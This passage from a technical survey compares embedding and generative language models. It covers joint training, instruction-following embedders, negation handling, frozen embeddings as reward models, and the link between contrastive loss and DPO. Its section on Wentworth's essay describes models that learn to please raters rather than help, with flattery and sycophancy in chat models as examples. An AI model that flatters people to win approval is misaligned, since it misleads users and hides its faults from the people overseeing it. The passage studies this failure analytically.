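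Developers can also restore an embedding model's ability to write. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Quality Matters* that specializing a language model for embedding can leave it producing empty, repetitive or incoherent text. They trained an existing embedder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, to write short explanations of queries and documents. They kept the contrastive loss and added a next-token loss, plus a penalty for moving the embeddings away from the original model's. The contrastive loss was already part of the embedder's training, so the next-token loss taught the model to write again.

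### Adding preference training

Muennighoff and colleagues then trained GritLM further with KTO, a preference method that learns from replies marked as good or bad, and did no more embedding training. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 74.8% to 86.7%, while its embedding score fell only from 66.8 to 66.7. Its average on the other five generation tests barely changed.

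The larger GritLM improved by a similar amount on AlpacaEval, from 84.0% to 95.3%, and its embedding score fell by half a point. Its mathematics score rose by 18 points, but its score on multilingual questions fell by 27 points.

These results show that a model can learn to write replies that a judge rates much higher while remaining about as good an encoder. Its vectors may still have changed, since the results show only that they remained about as useful. AlpacaEval is known to favour longer replies, so length may explain some of the higher win rate.

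### Whether the two losses interfere

GritLM's results suggest that one network can learn to embed and generate text without getting worse at either. In an early experiment, the jointly trained model scored 52.9 on generation, compared with 55.2 for instruction tuning alone. Muennighoff and colleagues closed the gap by changing how they averaged the next-token loss. Joint training takes more compute, since each step has to process both kinds of data.

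In *Think Then Embed*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. With contrastive training alone, its embedding score was 58.9. When they also trained it to write out its reasoning, the score fell to 52.3 with the two losses weighted equally and to 56.2 with the contrastive loss multiplied by 100. They suggest that the gradients of the two losses may conflict, or that the final layer is too specialized in choosing tokens to produce good embeddings, but they didn't test either explanation directly.

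They avoided the problem by training in two stages. They first trained the model to write its reasoning, then froze it and trained a separate component to turn its internal states into embeddings, so the second stage couldn't change what the model wrote. Simple components that summarized the final layer scored at most 49.3. A component made of eight layers copied from the model, which read from an earlier layer, scored 68.8. This was as good as a separately trained embedder that received the same kind of written reasoning (68.7).

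Liu and colleagues claim that embedding and writing can improve each other. ULME places four extra positions, called slots, between the question and the answer. The first slot's state is an embedding trained to match relevant documents. The last slot's state is trained, with another contrastive loss, to match the average of the model's states over the answer. This loss adjusts only the slot's state, so it doesn't pull the answer states toward whatever is easiest to match. The model learns to write the answer from an ordinary next-token loss.

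Much of the improvement claimed for ULME in text generation is that it lowers the original model's scores less than fine-tuning on written answers alone does. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 91.2 on GSM8K before either kind of training, 78.6 after fine-tuning on written answers alone, and 89.5 with ULME. On the coding test HumanEval, ULME scored higher than the original model, 72.6 to 71.3, but this is a difference of about two problems in a single training run.

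Liu and colleagues' own ablation also suggests that the help goes mainly in one direction:

| Losses used in ULME | Embedding | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Without matching questions to documents | 31.2 | 76.6 | 90.1 |
| Without matching the slot to the answer | 60.2 | 76.4 | 89.9 |
| Without next-token prediction | 61.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 |

Training the model to generate text improved its embeddings by 2.8 points, and the link between slot and answer improved them by 3.6 points. Removing the contrastive loss, which matches questions to documents, did not make the generated text worse.

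The three projects' results might differ because they take the embedding from different places. Cui and colleagues used a single state near the end of the text, which also had to help choose the next token. GritLM averages states that it computes separately with two-way attention, and ULME uses slots dedicated to the embedding. When Liu and colleagues removed ULME's slots and used the question's last state for both the embedding and next-token prediction, the embedding score fell from 63.8 to 58.6 and MMLU fell from 76.5 to 74.5. This supports the idea that sharing one state causes some of the conflict between the two tasks. But the projects also used different models, data and training methods, so sharing a state may not explain all of the difference.

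### Embedders that accept instructions

Many current embedders accept an instruction before the query, such as "Retrieve the answer to this question", but the instruction only changes the query's vector, and therefore which documents are closest to it. The documents usually get no instruction, so a search engine can embed them once and use the same vectors for many tasks.

Instruction following in an embedder is a narrower ability than in a chat model. If the instruction is to write a message in French declining a meeting, an embedder can at best retrieve one that someone has already written. Embedders often fail even at this narrower task.

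FollowIR is a 2024 benchmark that tests whether retrieval models follow detailed instructions. It changes an instruction so that some documents no longer qualify, then checks whether those documents move down the ranking. Its main score, p-MRR, has a maximum of 100 and is positive if the documents tend to move down, negative if they tend to move up, and 0 if the change has no effect. *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* (Zhuang, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of −3.9 and −1.1 for two versions of E5. Both were trained on ordinary pairs of queries and passages, which did little to teach them to respond correctly to such instructions.

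Zhuang and colleagues improved the scores with different training pairs. They had a language model write an instruction for each query and its passage, then write slightly wrong versions of the instruction and the query to use in negative examples. A second language model checked the results, leaving about 39,000 positive examples and twice as many negatives. Training on these raised the two E5 scores to 5.1 and 6.2, a clear improvement but still low on a scale that goes up to 100.

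The wrong instructions contributed only modestly. Zhuang and colleagues compared training losses on seven other models. The average p-MRR was about 2.2 when only wrong passages were used as negatives, and about 2.5 when wrong instructions were added. With wrong instructions alone, every model scored below zero.

#### When the nearest text is the wrong one

*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested eight embedders on much simpler instructions. The researchers first tried about 50 instructions, including irrelevant ones and a random string of letters, on standard tests. Relevant instructions usually did well, but irrelevant ones often did about as well. For one of the strongest embedders, the random string was among the best instructions for finding answers to science questions. On this science test, the instructions that moved the query's vector least tended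 to score highest for seven of the eight embedders.

An embedder can pass such a test while mostly ignoring the instruction, because nearly all the candidates are answers. Myntti and colleagues made the instruction matter by adding a paraphrase of each query to the candidates. For the meeting prompt, the paraphrase might be "What's a polite way to turn down a meeting?" It is closer in meaning to the prompt than any answer could be, but the instruction is to find an answer.

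On SQuAD, a dataset of questions and the paragraphs that answer them, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B usually returned the paraphrase. It ranked the correct paragraph first for 1.4% of questions, down from 72.4%. The correct paragraph was still in the top five 77.8% of the time, so the embedder generally scored it as relevant, but below the paraphrase.

Results on translation varied more. The instruction asked for the translation of an English sentence, and the added distractor was an English paraphrase of it. With the best instruction and language for each embedder, two of the eight still found the translation more than 95% of the time, while the other six found it between 25% and 67% of the time. An encoder can therefore learn to use an instruction to choose between two kinds of match. But the ability didn't carry over to science questions, where the same two embedders ranked the right answer first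 for fewer than 1% of questions once the paraphrases were present.

#### What fine-tuning repaired

Myntti and colleagues suspected that the embedders had rarely seen negatives of this kind. Some contrastive recipes use other questions in the batch as negatives, but two random questions are rarely paraphrases of each other, so the encoder can separate them by topic without using the instruction.

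They therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on questions that each had two possible partners, an answer and a paraphrase. When the instruction was to find an answer, the answer was the positive and the paraphrase could be a negative. When the instruction was to find text of similar meaning, these roles were reversed. Because the question was the same in both cases, the encoder had to use the instruction to tell which partner was correct.

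| Candidates on SQuAD | Correct paragraph first, before | Correct paragraph first, after |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs only | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Paragraphs and unrelated questions | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Paragraphs and paraphrases | 1.4% | 47.0% |

Fine-tuning on the same questions and answers without these negatives didn't help with paraphrases, so the improvement came from the negatives, not from more training on SQuAD. Most of the improvement appeared within the first third of one pass through the training data. Scores on a broad set of other embedding tasks changed little, and scores on science questions with paraphrases improved only slightly.

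This corrected which match the encoder returned for a particular instruction. Myntti and colleagues had to specify the correct match for each instruction in the training pairs, and the limited improvement on science questions suggests that what the encoder learned was fairly specific to those pairs.

### Letting a language model work out the instruction

Some instructions require reasoning before a search can succeed. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the task is to find the part of a photograph that shows the "vehicle second closest to camera". In their method, a language model first examines the photograph and writes that this vehicle is bright yellow on top and deep blue below. The embedder then uses this description along with the original instruction.

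On an image benchmark, CLIP scored 53.0 on retrieval tasks but only 9.1 on questions about images, which it answered by comparing vectors to choose from a list. CLIP had no training on the benchmark, so its score partly reflects unfamiliar tasks. A 2-billion-parameter embedder with contrastive training on the benchmark is a better comparison, and it scored 49.4 on the questions. A 72-billion-parameter embedder reached 74.3 when a language model of the same size wrote out its reasoning first.

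The larger model's knowledge accounts for part of that gain. When a 2-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger one wrote the reasoning, the score was 62.7. Without that training, the small model's reasoning gave 57.3, still 7.9 points above the embedder with no written reasoning. The embedder also contributed, since passing the written reasoning alone to a standard text encoder worked much less well. But a model that had learned to predict tokens handled the part of the instruction that needed several steps of reasoning.

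### Prompting a base model

A base model can often follow instructions without any change to its weights if the prompt makes a good reply the likely continuation. For example, to get help with declining a meeting, we could write three other questions, each followed by a polite and practical answer, and then add the meeting prompt and the word "Answer". Since an answer follows each of the earlier questions, one will probably follow this prompt too, and the model is less likely to continue with another question.

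In terms of the policy, the examples c change the distribution that the model writes from:

π(y | x) becomes π(y | c, x)

The weights stay the same, but the useful reply can be much more probable under the second distribution. This is possible because next-token pretraining trains the model to predict what comes next from earlier text, including the pattern of a conversation or a list of solved problems.

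The GritLM experiment shows the effect of losing this ability. Mistral without further training answered 44.5% of the school mathematics questions correctly with eight solved problems in the prompt, and 55.6% of the reasoning puzzles with three solved puzzles. The version given only contrastive training after pretraining scored 1% and 0% with the same number of examples. Prompting worked on Mistral because of its next-token pretraining. The other version had the same pretraining, so the later contrastive training explains why prompting stopped working.

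Muennighoff and colleagues also tried giving GritLM a solved example before the text it had to embed, which lowered the score on 10 of 12 datasets. On one dataset of arguments, the score fell from 63.2 to 51.7. They included such examples in about 5% of the training data for another version, but it didn't learn to use them well either. An example that helps a model write the next answer can add irrelevant content to an embedding.

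Prompting doesn't replace further training. GPT-3 lost most of its comparisons with InstructGPT, even with worked examples in its prompt. Recent base models may respond better to prompts partly because their midtraining data, like Olmo 3's, includes instructions. Models learn from this data by predicting tokens, as they do in instruction tuning.

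## Why similarity in meaning does not determine preference

An encoder instructed to find an answer could follow the instruction correctly and still return the rude reply, because both replies answer the question about declining a meeting. In the invented embeddings, the prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the useful reply and 0.94 with the rude one, but this gap means little because slightly different numbers would reverse the order. Contrastive training may include no information about which reply people prefer.

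### Reversing every verdict

Imagine a second world in which the texts are the same as in ours but every rater gives the opposite verdict. Raters there prefer the rude reply to "It depends", and "It depends" to the useful reply. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, multiplying every reward by −1 swaps the two probabilities in each comparison, so the best-fitting rewards become 0 for the rude reply, −1 for "It depends" and −2 for the useful reply. With β = 1, RLHF then pushes the policy the other way:

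| Reply | Before RLHF | After RLHF, usual verdicts | After RLHF, reversed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| "It depends" | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Useful reply | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Contrastive training produces the same encoder in both worlds because its loss depends only on which texts are paired. With the same pairs and the same random initialization, every training step computes the same gradient. Unsupervised embedding alignment takes the resulting vectors as input, so it also finds the same map.

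Any rule that chooses between replies using only their embeddings, such as picking the one closest to the prompt, makes the same choices in both worlds. Because every preference is reversed in the second world, a rule that agrees with raters 70% of the time in ours agrees with them only 30% of the time there. We could work out which world we are in from a single reliable preference comparison, but not from the embeddings.

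Similarity can still help predict preferences, because actual raters rarely like off-topic replies and will often prefer those closer to the prompt. The argument also assumes that nobody used approval to choose the training pairs. Even without votes or ratings, ordinary text contains traces of what people like. If people preferred rude advice, they would probably write more of it, and the web would provide different pairs. Reversing the verdicts while keeping the texts fixed isolates what the verdicts add.

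### Votes in the training pairs

The premise is false for the E5 encoders. Wang and colleagues used Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers and removed Reddit comments with a score below 1. After all filtering, about 60 million of the roughly 270 million pairs came from Reddit and 19 million from Stack Exchange. Votes helped select almost 30% of the pairs, so reversing them would have changed the training data.

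The Reddit filter was weak. A comment starts with a score of 1 because its author's vote counts, so the filter mainly removed comments that other users had voted down. Training also never used the removed comments as negatives, so this stage had no examples pairing a popular reply with an unpopular one to the same post.

This choice of negatives limits what the encoder can learn from votes. The best contrastive score depends on p(y | x) / p(y), which compares how often a reply follows one question with how often it appears in general. Suppose rude replies make up the same share of answers to every question, and voters keep a reply y with a probability k(y) that doesn't depend on the question. If Z is the share of all pairs that survive, the new ratio is

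[ k(y) p(y | x) / Z ] / [ k(y) p(y) / Z ] = p(y | x) / p(y)

The votes make rude replies rarer among the positives and the negatives to the same degree, so the best score for a rude reply doesn't change.

Approval remains in the score when it depends on the question. If voters reject an answer to one programming question because it is wrong, but accept the same answer to another question, training rewards the encoder for scoring the two pairs differently. The encoder should therefore learn more from votes about whether an answer fits its question than about whether people like polite answers. A real encoder only approximates the best score, so some general approval may still affect its vectors. The same reasoning applies when a chat model writes the training pairs, because its polite style appears in both the positives and the negatives.

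### Opposites with similar vectors

Embeddings can also blur differences that matter to almost any preference. "Thank them for the invitation" and "Don't thank them for the invitation" give opposite advice in nearly the same words. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how encoders handle such sentences. He took sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. He then compared the encoder's similarity score for the original pair with its score for the first sentence and the negated version.

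People rated one pair of sentences, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", as almost equivalent. Eight of nine encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave the negation and the paraphrase the same similarity.

For pairs that people rated as very different, a sentence's negation was closer to it than the other sentence in the pair was in 99.27% of cases, averaged across encoders. This may be reasonable, because a sentence and its negation at least share a topic. The results for near-equivalent pairs are more worrying, because the paraphrase was closer than the negation in only 77.25% of cases.

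Cao also found that the vectors contain more information about negation than their cosines reflect. He took a set of sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation, and measured how much each entry of the vector helped to distinguish the paraphrase from the negation. He then gave the helpful entries more weight, which significantly improved performance on negation tasks without changing the encoder. He kept the original weights for other tasks, since a search engine may need to find a document whether it affirms or denies a claim.

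Some of the apparent blindness to negation comes from how people build the tests. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it can change nearly every word. A test that compares natural negations with natural paraphrases therefore mixes up the effects of meaning and wording. Frias wrote matched examples in which reversals and agreements shared similar amounts of wording with the original.

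He measured the chance that an agreement scores higher than a reversal, so guessing gives 0.5. When he compared closely worded reversals with loosely worded agreements, that chance was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests. With wording balanced, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when he compared complete reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words. These two encoders can detect a reversal fairly well, but differences in wording normally hide this. He used only ten pairs of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

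The difference in wording still matters in practice because real edits aren't matched in this way. Frias tested a safety check meant to detect when a rewrite had changed an instruction. It raised an alarm if the cosine between the two versions fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 harmful edits, including one with a cosine of 0.96 that changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much, since even one tuned on the test data was only slightly better than guessing. The encoder did worst on edits that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should".

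Training on better pairs can help, but it is hard to tell by how much. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined versions of CLIP trained partly on captions that differed by a negation. These models found more matching images than ordinary CLIP on a standard negation benchmark. But the usual score only measures whether a labelled match appears near the top of the results, so a model can score higher by recognizing the scene better, without handling "no" or "not" correctly. The highest score came from a model trained on several kinds of contrast, including spatial relations, rather than one trained mainly on negation.

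The reversed-verdict argument does not depend on encoders handling negation poorly. An encoder could distinguish "withhold" from "administer" perfectly and still provide no reason to prefer either instruction.

### Adding labels to frozen embeddings

A few labels can turn the running example's vectors into a reward model. Suppose the reward is w · v, where v is a reply's embedding and w is a list of weights to learn. The useful reply is (0.6, 0.8), the rude reply is (0.96, 0.28) and the Danube sentence is (−0.6, 0.8). If the only label is that the useful reply beats the rude one, we might set w to the difference between their vectors, (−0.36, 0.52). The useful reply then scores 0.20 and the rude one −0.20, but the Danube sentence scores highest, at 0.63.

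A second verdict, that the useful reply is better than the Danube sentence, rules out these weights. The weights w = (1, 1) fit both verdicts, giving scores of 1.40 for the useful reply, 1.24 for the rude one and 0.20 for the Danube sentence. If raters reversed both verdicts, w = (−1, −1) would fit just as well. Either ranking can be learned from the same vectors, and the raters' labels determine which one is.

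In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a larger scale. They took prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, generated ten replies to each, and used an existing reward model to compare pairs of replies. They then trained small networks (typically with fewer than 0.6 million parameters) and decision trees to predict the results of these comparisons from frozen 2,048-number embeddings, and compared them with reward models made by fine-tuning whole language models.

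On the harmlessness data, the small models consistently matched the fine-tuned ones. On the helpfulness data, they did worse than a fine-tuned Gemma 2B, which improved more with additional and more accurate labels. The small models beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 throughout. They also matched or beat the fine-tuned models when labels were scarce or unreliable, including when about 45% were wrong. The small models also need much less computation. With 10,000 examples, the decision trees took eight seconds to train and test on an ordinary processor, while Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a graphics card.

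The embeddings came from Gemma 2B, which learned by predicting tokens, so this is only indirect evidence about contrastive encoders. The labels also came from a reward model instead of people, and a network may be easier to imitate than a varied group of raters. But the experiment shows that frozen vectors can contain much of the information a reward model needs. At an error rate of 45%, the labels are right only slightly more often than wrong, and above 50% the small models would start to learn the reverse of the intended preferences.

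Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, looked at what language models represent before and after reward training. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict people's labels from its final internal state. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Harmless or harmful | Helpful or unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base model | 68.7 | 60.1 |
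| RM-Gemma-2B, reward model | 54.5 | 71.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat model | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, reward model | 90.9 | 71.1 |

Always choosing the larger class would score about 58% on the helpfulness data, so the base model's 60.1% is probably little better than giving the same answer every time. Its harmlessness result is more convincing. This fits the pattern that Sun and colleagues found, perhaps because harmful replies often have a recognizable topic or tone, while helpfulness depends on how the details of a reply fit the question.

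Reward training can also remove information. RM-Gemma-2B did better than the base model on helpfulness but much worse on harmlessness, where it scored 54.5%. Another reward model got exactly the same harmlessness score, so 54.5% may simply be the share of the more common label. The two Gemma models come from different generations, which makes the comparison imperfect. The chat model had already gone through preference training, so its higher scores don't show what prediction alone can teach.

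GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, who trained embeddings specifically to represent preferences. Cosine similarity between two replies is the same in either order, so it can't express that the first beats the second. Zhang and colleagues use a score that changes sign when the replies swap places. For two-number embeddings (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), it is

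s(1 beats 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

If the second entry is always 1, the score is a₁ − a₂, the difference in reward. If both entries can vary, the score can also represent cyclic preferences. For example, when three vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. The model learned such cycles almost perfectly, while a standard reward model did no better than chance. Geometry can therefore represent preference very well, but Zhang and colleagues had to train their model on preference labels, and reversing those labels would reverse the cycle.

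### Human-like similarity and learning values

Good representations may reduce the amount of feedback a model needs to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether models that judge similarity as people do also learn people's values faster. In their example, a robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy should conclude that other kinds of theft are wrong too, without trying them.

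If the robot represents actions by their similarities, it can estimate the values of new actions with the formula

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the ratings of the rated actions, with zero as neutral. K contains the similarities among those actions, and K* contains their similarities to the new actions. With one rated action and a similarity of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 times the rating, so a rating of −1 for stealing candy gives −0.8 for a similar theft.

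The formula also shows that similarity alone can't determine whether an estimate is positive or negative. If every rating in y changes sign, every estimate changes sign too, even though K and K* stay the same. Human-like similarities would help the robot learn the reversed values just as quickly.

In the experiment, people rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions and the similarity of each pair. The learning program used similarities from one language model at a time. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose an action and received a noisy version of its human morality rating. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

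Programs with more human-like similarities chose better actions in the second phase. Human-likeness had a correlation of 0.63 with the average morality rating and −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. The evidence that these programs also learn more safely is weaker. During the learning phase, human-likeness had a correlation of 0.36 with the average rating, but the number of immoral choices rose slightly with human-likeness (0.14). For other values, including honesty and fairness, bad choices fell slightly as human-likeness increased.

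Wynn and colleagues call human-like representation "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values. When the program had to learn the length of each description instead of its morality in a control test, human-like similarities weren't the best choice. These similarities also didn't help it predict how difficult people would find new actions. The human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the program learned averages across raters, which leave out disagreement. Similarity may not capture disagreement well either. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that language models usually made the same similarity choices as the majority of people, but the distances inside the models didn't reflect how much people disagreed.

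Similarity may also predict how training on one value affects others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained language models toward particular values and measured how a wide range of other values changed. The more similar a model's internal states were when it applied two values, the better the researchers could predict whether training on one would affect the other. They used such internal states to organize 266 values found in real conversations. Developers could use this to anticipate side effects, but they would still have to decide which value to train.

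### Learning values and pointing to them

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* makes the most ambitious case for getting values from prediction. He argues that a network trained only to predict might learn a model of human values that later feedback could use. He puts the chance of the whole process working at about 10%.

Wentworth distinguishes learning values from pointing to them. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values. In that sense it would contain their values, just as their bodies do. But however accurate its predictions were, we wouldn't know which part of the simulation to use if we wanted to build a machine that pursued those values.

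Neural networks may make it easier to point to a concept. A simulation of a forest has no single variable for "tree", but trained networks often represent trees with one neuron or one direction in their internal states. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has almost no predictable effect far away, so a network with limited capacity does better by storing only the summary.

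He thinks something similar may happen with people and their values, and gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will develop a simple internal representation of human values. If a system has such a representation, he gives a 10–20% chance that training on feedback will make the system use it. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, hence the overall figure of about 10%.

The second step is difficult because feedback measures what raters approve of, which is only a proxy for what they value. The useful reply ranks above the rude one whether the goal is "help the person asking" or "please the rater". The two goals differ on flattery, which may please a rater without helping anyone. If the ratings clearly reward flattery, "please the rater" fits them better. If the ratings are too noisy to show whether flattery is rewarded, it might be easier for a system that already represents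 human values to use that representation than to work out how raters behave.

The data would therefore need to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal the flaws in the rating process. Wentworth says that data of this quality may not exist. He expects the most likely failure to be a system that appears to do what people want, because developers keep whichever versions seem to work. Sycophancy in later chat models is a mild example of training favouring approval over accuracy.

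Two long reviews beneath the essay accept parts of this argument but consider it too optimistic. One reviewer asks what "human values" means. If it means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, nobody can recognize examples to use as labels. If it means whatever people use the phrase for, a model can learn that directly from text, but the result would be contradictory and full of displays of virtue. The reviewer thinks 10% is much too high. Success would also require ways to choose the right concept and to detect when it stops applying in unfamiliar situations.

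The other reviewer restates the argument in terms of how much data is needed. If values are easier to describe using concepts the model has already learned, it can learn them from fewer labels. Prediction can't remove the need for labels, though, and some assumption still has to connect them to the values. The results from frozen embeddings fit this version well, since Sun and colleagues' small models learned from as few as 500 comparisons but still needed some.

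In response to the reviews, Wentworth clarified that he is confident only about the inputs to human values. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people, and he expects many kinds of system to learn those concepts. He is much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, since they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. The argument needs only that values be simple to express once a model has the other concepts. Harmful replies can be identified from frozen states, which is some evidence for this, but a label such as "harmful" covers only a small part of what people value.

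In 2025, some readers took the vec2vec results as possible support for natural abstractions. On this reading, as in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the shared geometry comes more from the world than from any one network. The evidence is indirect, because vec2vec translated embeddings of whole texts, and the internal states of chat models may be less alike. Some of the match could also come from features unrelated to meaning, such as how often particular tokens occur.

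A reliable translation would still be useful. Wentworth notes that researchers who found a simple representation of values in one model would want a way to transfer it to new ones. In the running example, a quarter turn maps the first encoder's space to the second's and changes the reward weights from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The useful reply's vector becomes (−0.8, 0.6), but its reward is still 1.40, and the rude reply and the Danube sentence also keep their scores. If the raters had given the opposite verdicts, the same quarter turn would transfer the reversed weights just as accurately.

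## Where the loss functions coincide, and what still separates the methods

Contrastive training and RLHF learn from different information, but they can share a loss function. With one positive and one negative, the InfoNCE loss is the same as the loss that trains a reward model. A further substitution gives direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The trained model still depends on who or what chose the positive, and on whether the score comes from embeddings or from the probabilities of replies.

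### One formula, two kinds of pair

For an item x with a true partner y⁺ and a single negative y⁻, the InfoNCE loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)) + exp(s(x, y⁻)) ) ]

Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(s(x, y⁺)) gives

L = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score s in place of the reward r. In the contrastive example, the question about declining a meeting scored 8 with the useful reply and 6 with the rescheduling answer. In the RLHF example, the useful reply had a reward of 2 and the rude reply had a reward of 0. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both models give the useful reply a probability of 0.88 and have a loss of 0.13.

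The optimal scores differ because the training pairs come from different sources. When the pairs are prompts and replies that occur together, the optimal score is log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], ignoring a term that depends only on x. This score measures how strongly the reply is associated with the prompt. When the pairs come from human verdicts, the optimal difference between two replies' scores is the log odds that a rater picks the first over the second. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this equals the difference in reward.

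Suppose that the rude reply is as specific to the meeting question as the useful one, so that each follows it once in a thousand times and other questions once in a million. "It depends" is equally common after every question. The two kinds of training then lead to these scores:

| Reply | Best score from co-occurring pairs | Reward from verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reply | 6.9 | 2 |
| Rude reply | 6.9 | 0 |
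| "It depends" | 0 | 1 |

The useful and rude replies get equal match scores from co-occurring pairs, although raters choose the useful one 88% of the time. The rude reply also scores far above "It depends", but raters prefer "It depends" to the rude reply 73% of the time.

### From the RLHF optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the RLHF optimum, in which each reply's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

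r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

We can't calculate Z(x) for a real model, but it is the same for all replies to one prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy π that we are training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l:

L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

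DPO is therefore InfoNCE with one negative and the score s(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

The example with three replies shows this. At β = 1, RLHF changed the probability of the rude reply from 0.6 to 0.28, "It depends" from 0.3 to 0.38 and the useful reply from 0.1 to 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77, or log Z(x), below the original reward of 0, 1 or 2. The differences between the rewards are therefore unchanged, and the comparisons depend only on those differences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Contrastive scores are likewise determined only up to their c(x) term.

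In a training step, the policy and the reference model each calculate the probabilities of two existing replies. The two models start out identical, so both replies' scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, each with weight β σ(s_l − s_w). This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the rejected one's. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate. The loss has no separate KL penalty because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model imposes the KL constraint implicitly.

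Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including RLHF with PPO, at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and generating dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover all the relevant replies and the network can represent that policy. With limited comparisons, the two methods can produce different policies.

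DPO changes what a model writes because its score is computed from the model's probabilities for replies, whereas an encoder's score is the cosine similarity between embeddings. The choice of score is separate from the choice of pairs. SAMI, for example, trains a policy without preference labels, using a contrastive loss on replies and the written principles behind them.

### Other methods built on the link

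Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive a preference loss from InfoNCE. They imagine K replies to one prompt, one from the RLHF optimum and the rest from the reference model, and ask which one came from the optimum. Bayes' rule applies as in ordinary InfoNCE, but the ratio of the two distributions is now exp(r/β) / Z(x), so the best score is r/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt. InfoNCE recovers the reward here because the imagined positives come from a policy already optimized for that reward.

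Nobody can draw samples from that policy before training it, so Chen and colleagues take existing replies with numerical ratings and convert the ratings into target probabilities, using a softmax with temperature α. For ratings of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, the targets are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. As α approaches zero, the best reply's target approaches 1, and with two replies the loss becomes DPO's. DPO is therefore a limiting case of their method, InfoNCA, although the two derivations interpret the label differently. Rafailov and colleagues treat the label as one choice by a rater who might have chosen otherwise, while InfoNCA in this limit treats the higher-rated reply as certainly correct.

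The extra replies helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 64,000 instructions, each with four replies rated by GPT-4. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 also scores, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per instruction. DPO on all six pairs of the four replies scored 7.38, so the additional data alone does not explain InfoNCA's improvement. These tests may favour methods that learn GPT-4's ratings closely.

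Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, apply a similar loss to sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements. They doubt that people compare sequences by adding up rewards. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, two failed attempts both earn zero, even if one moved toward the goal and the other moved away. People would probably prefer the first. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. In the version of reinforcement learning they use, this shortfall is proportional to the log-probability of the action under the optimal policy. The score of a sequence is then

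α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | zₜ)

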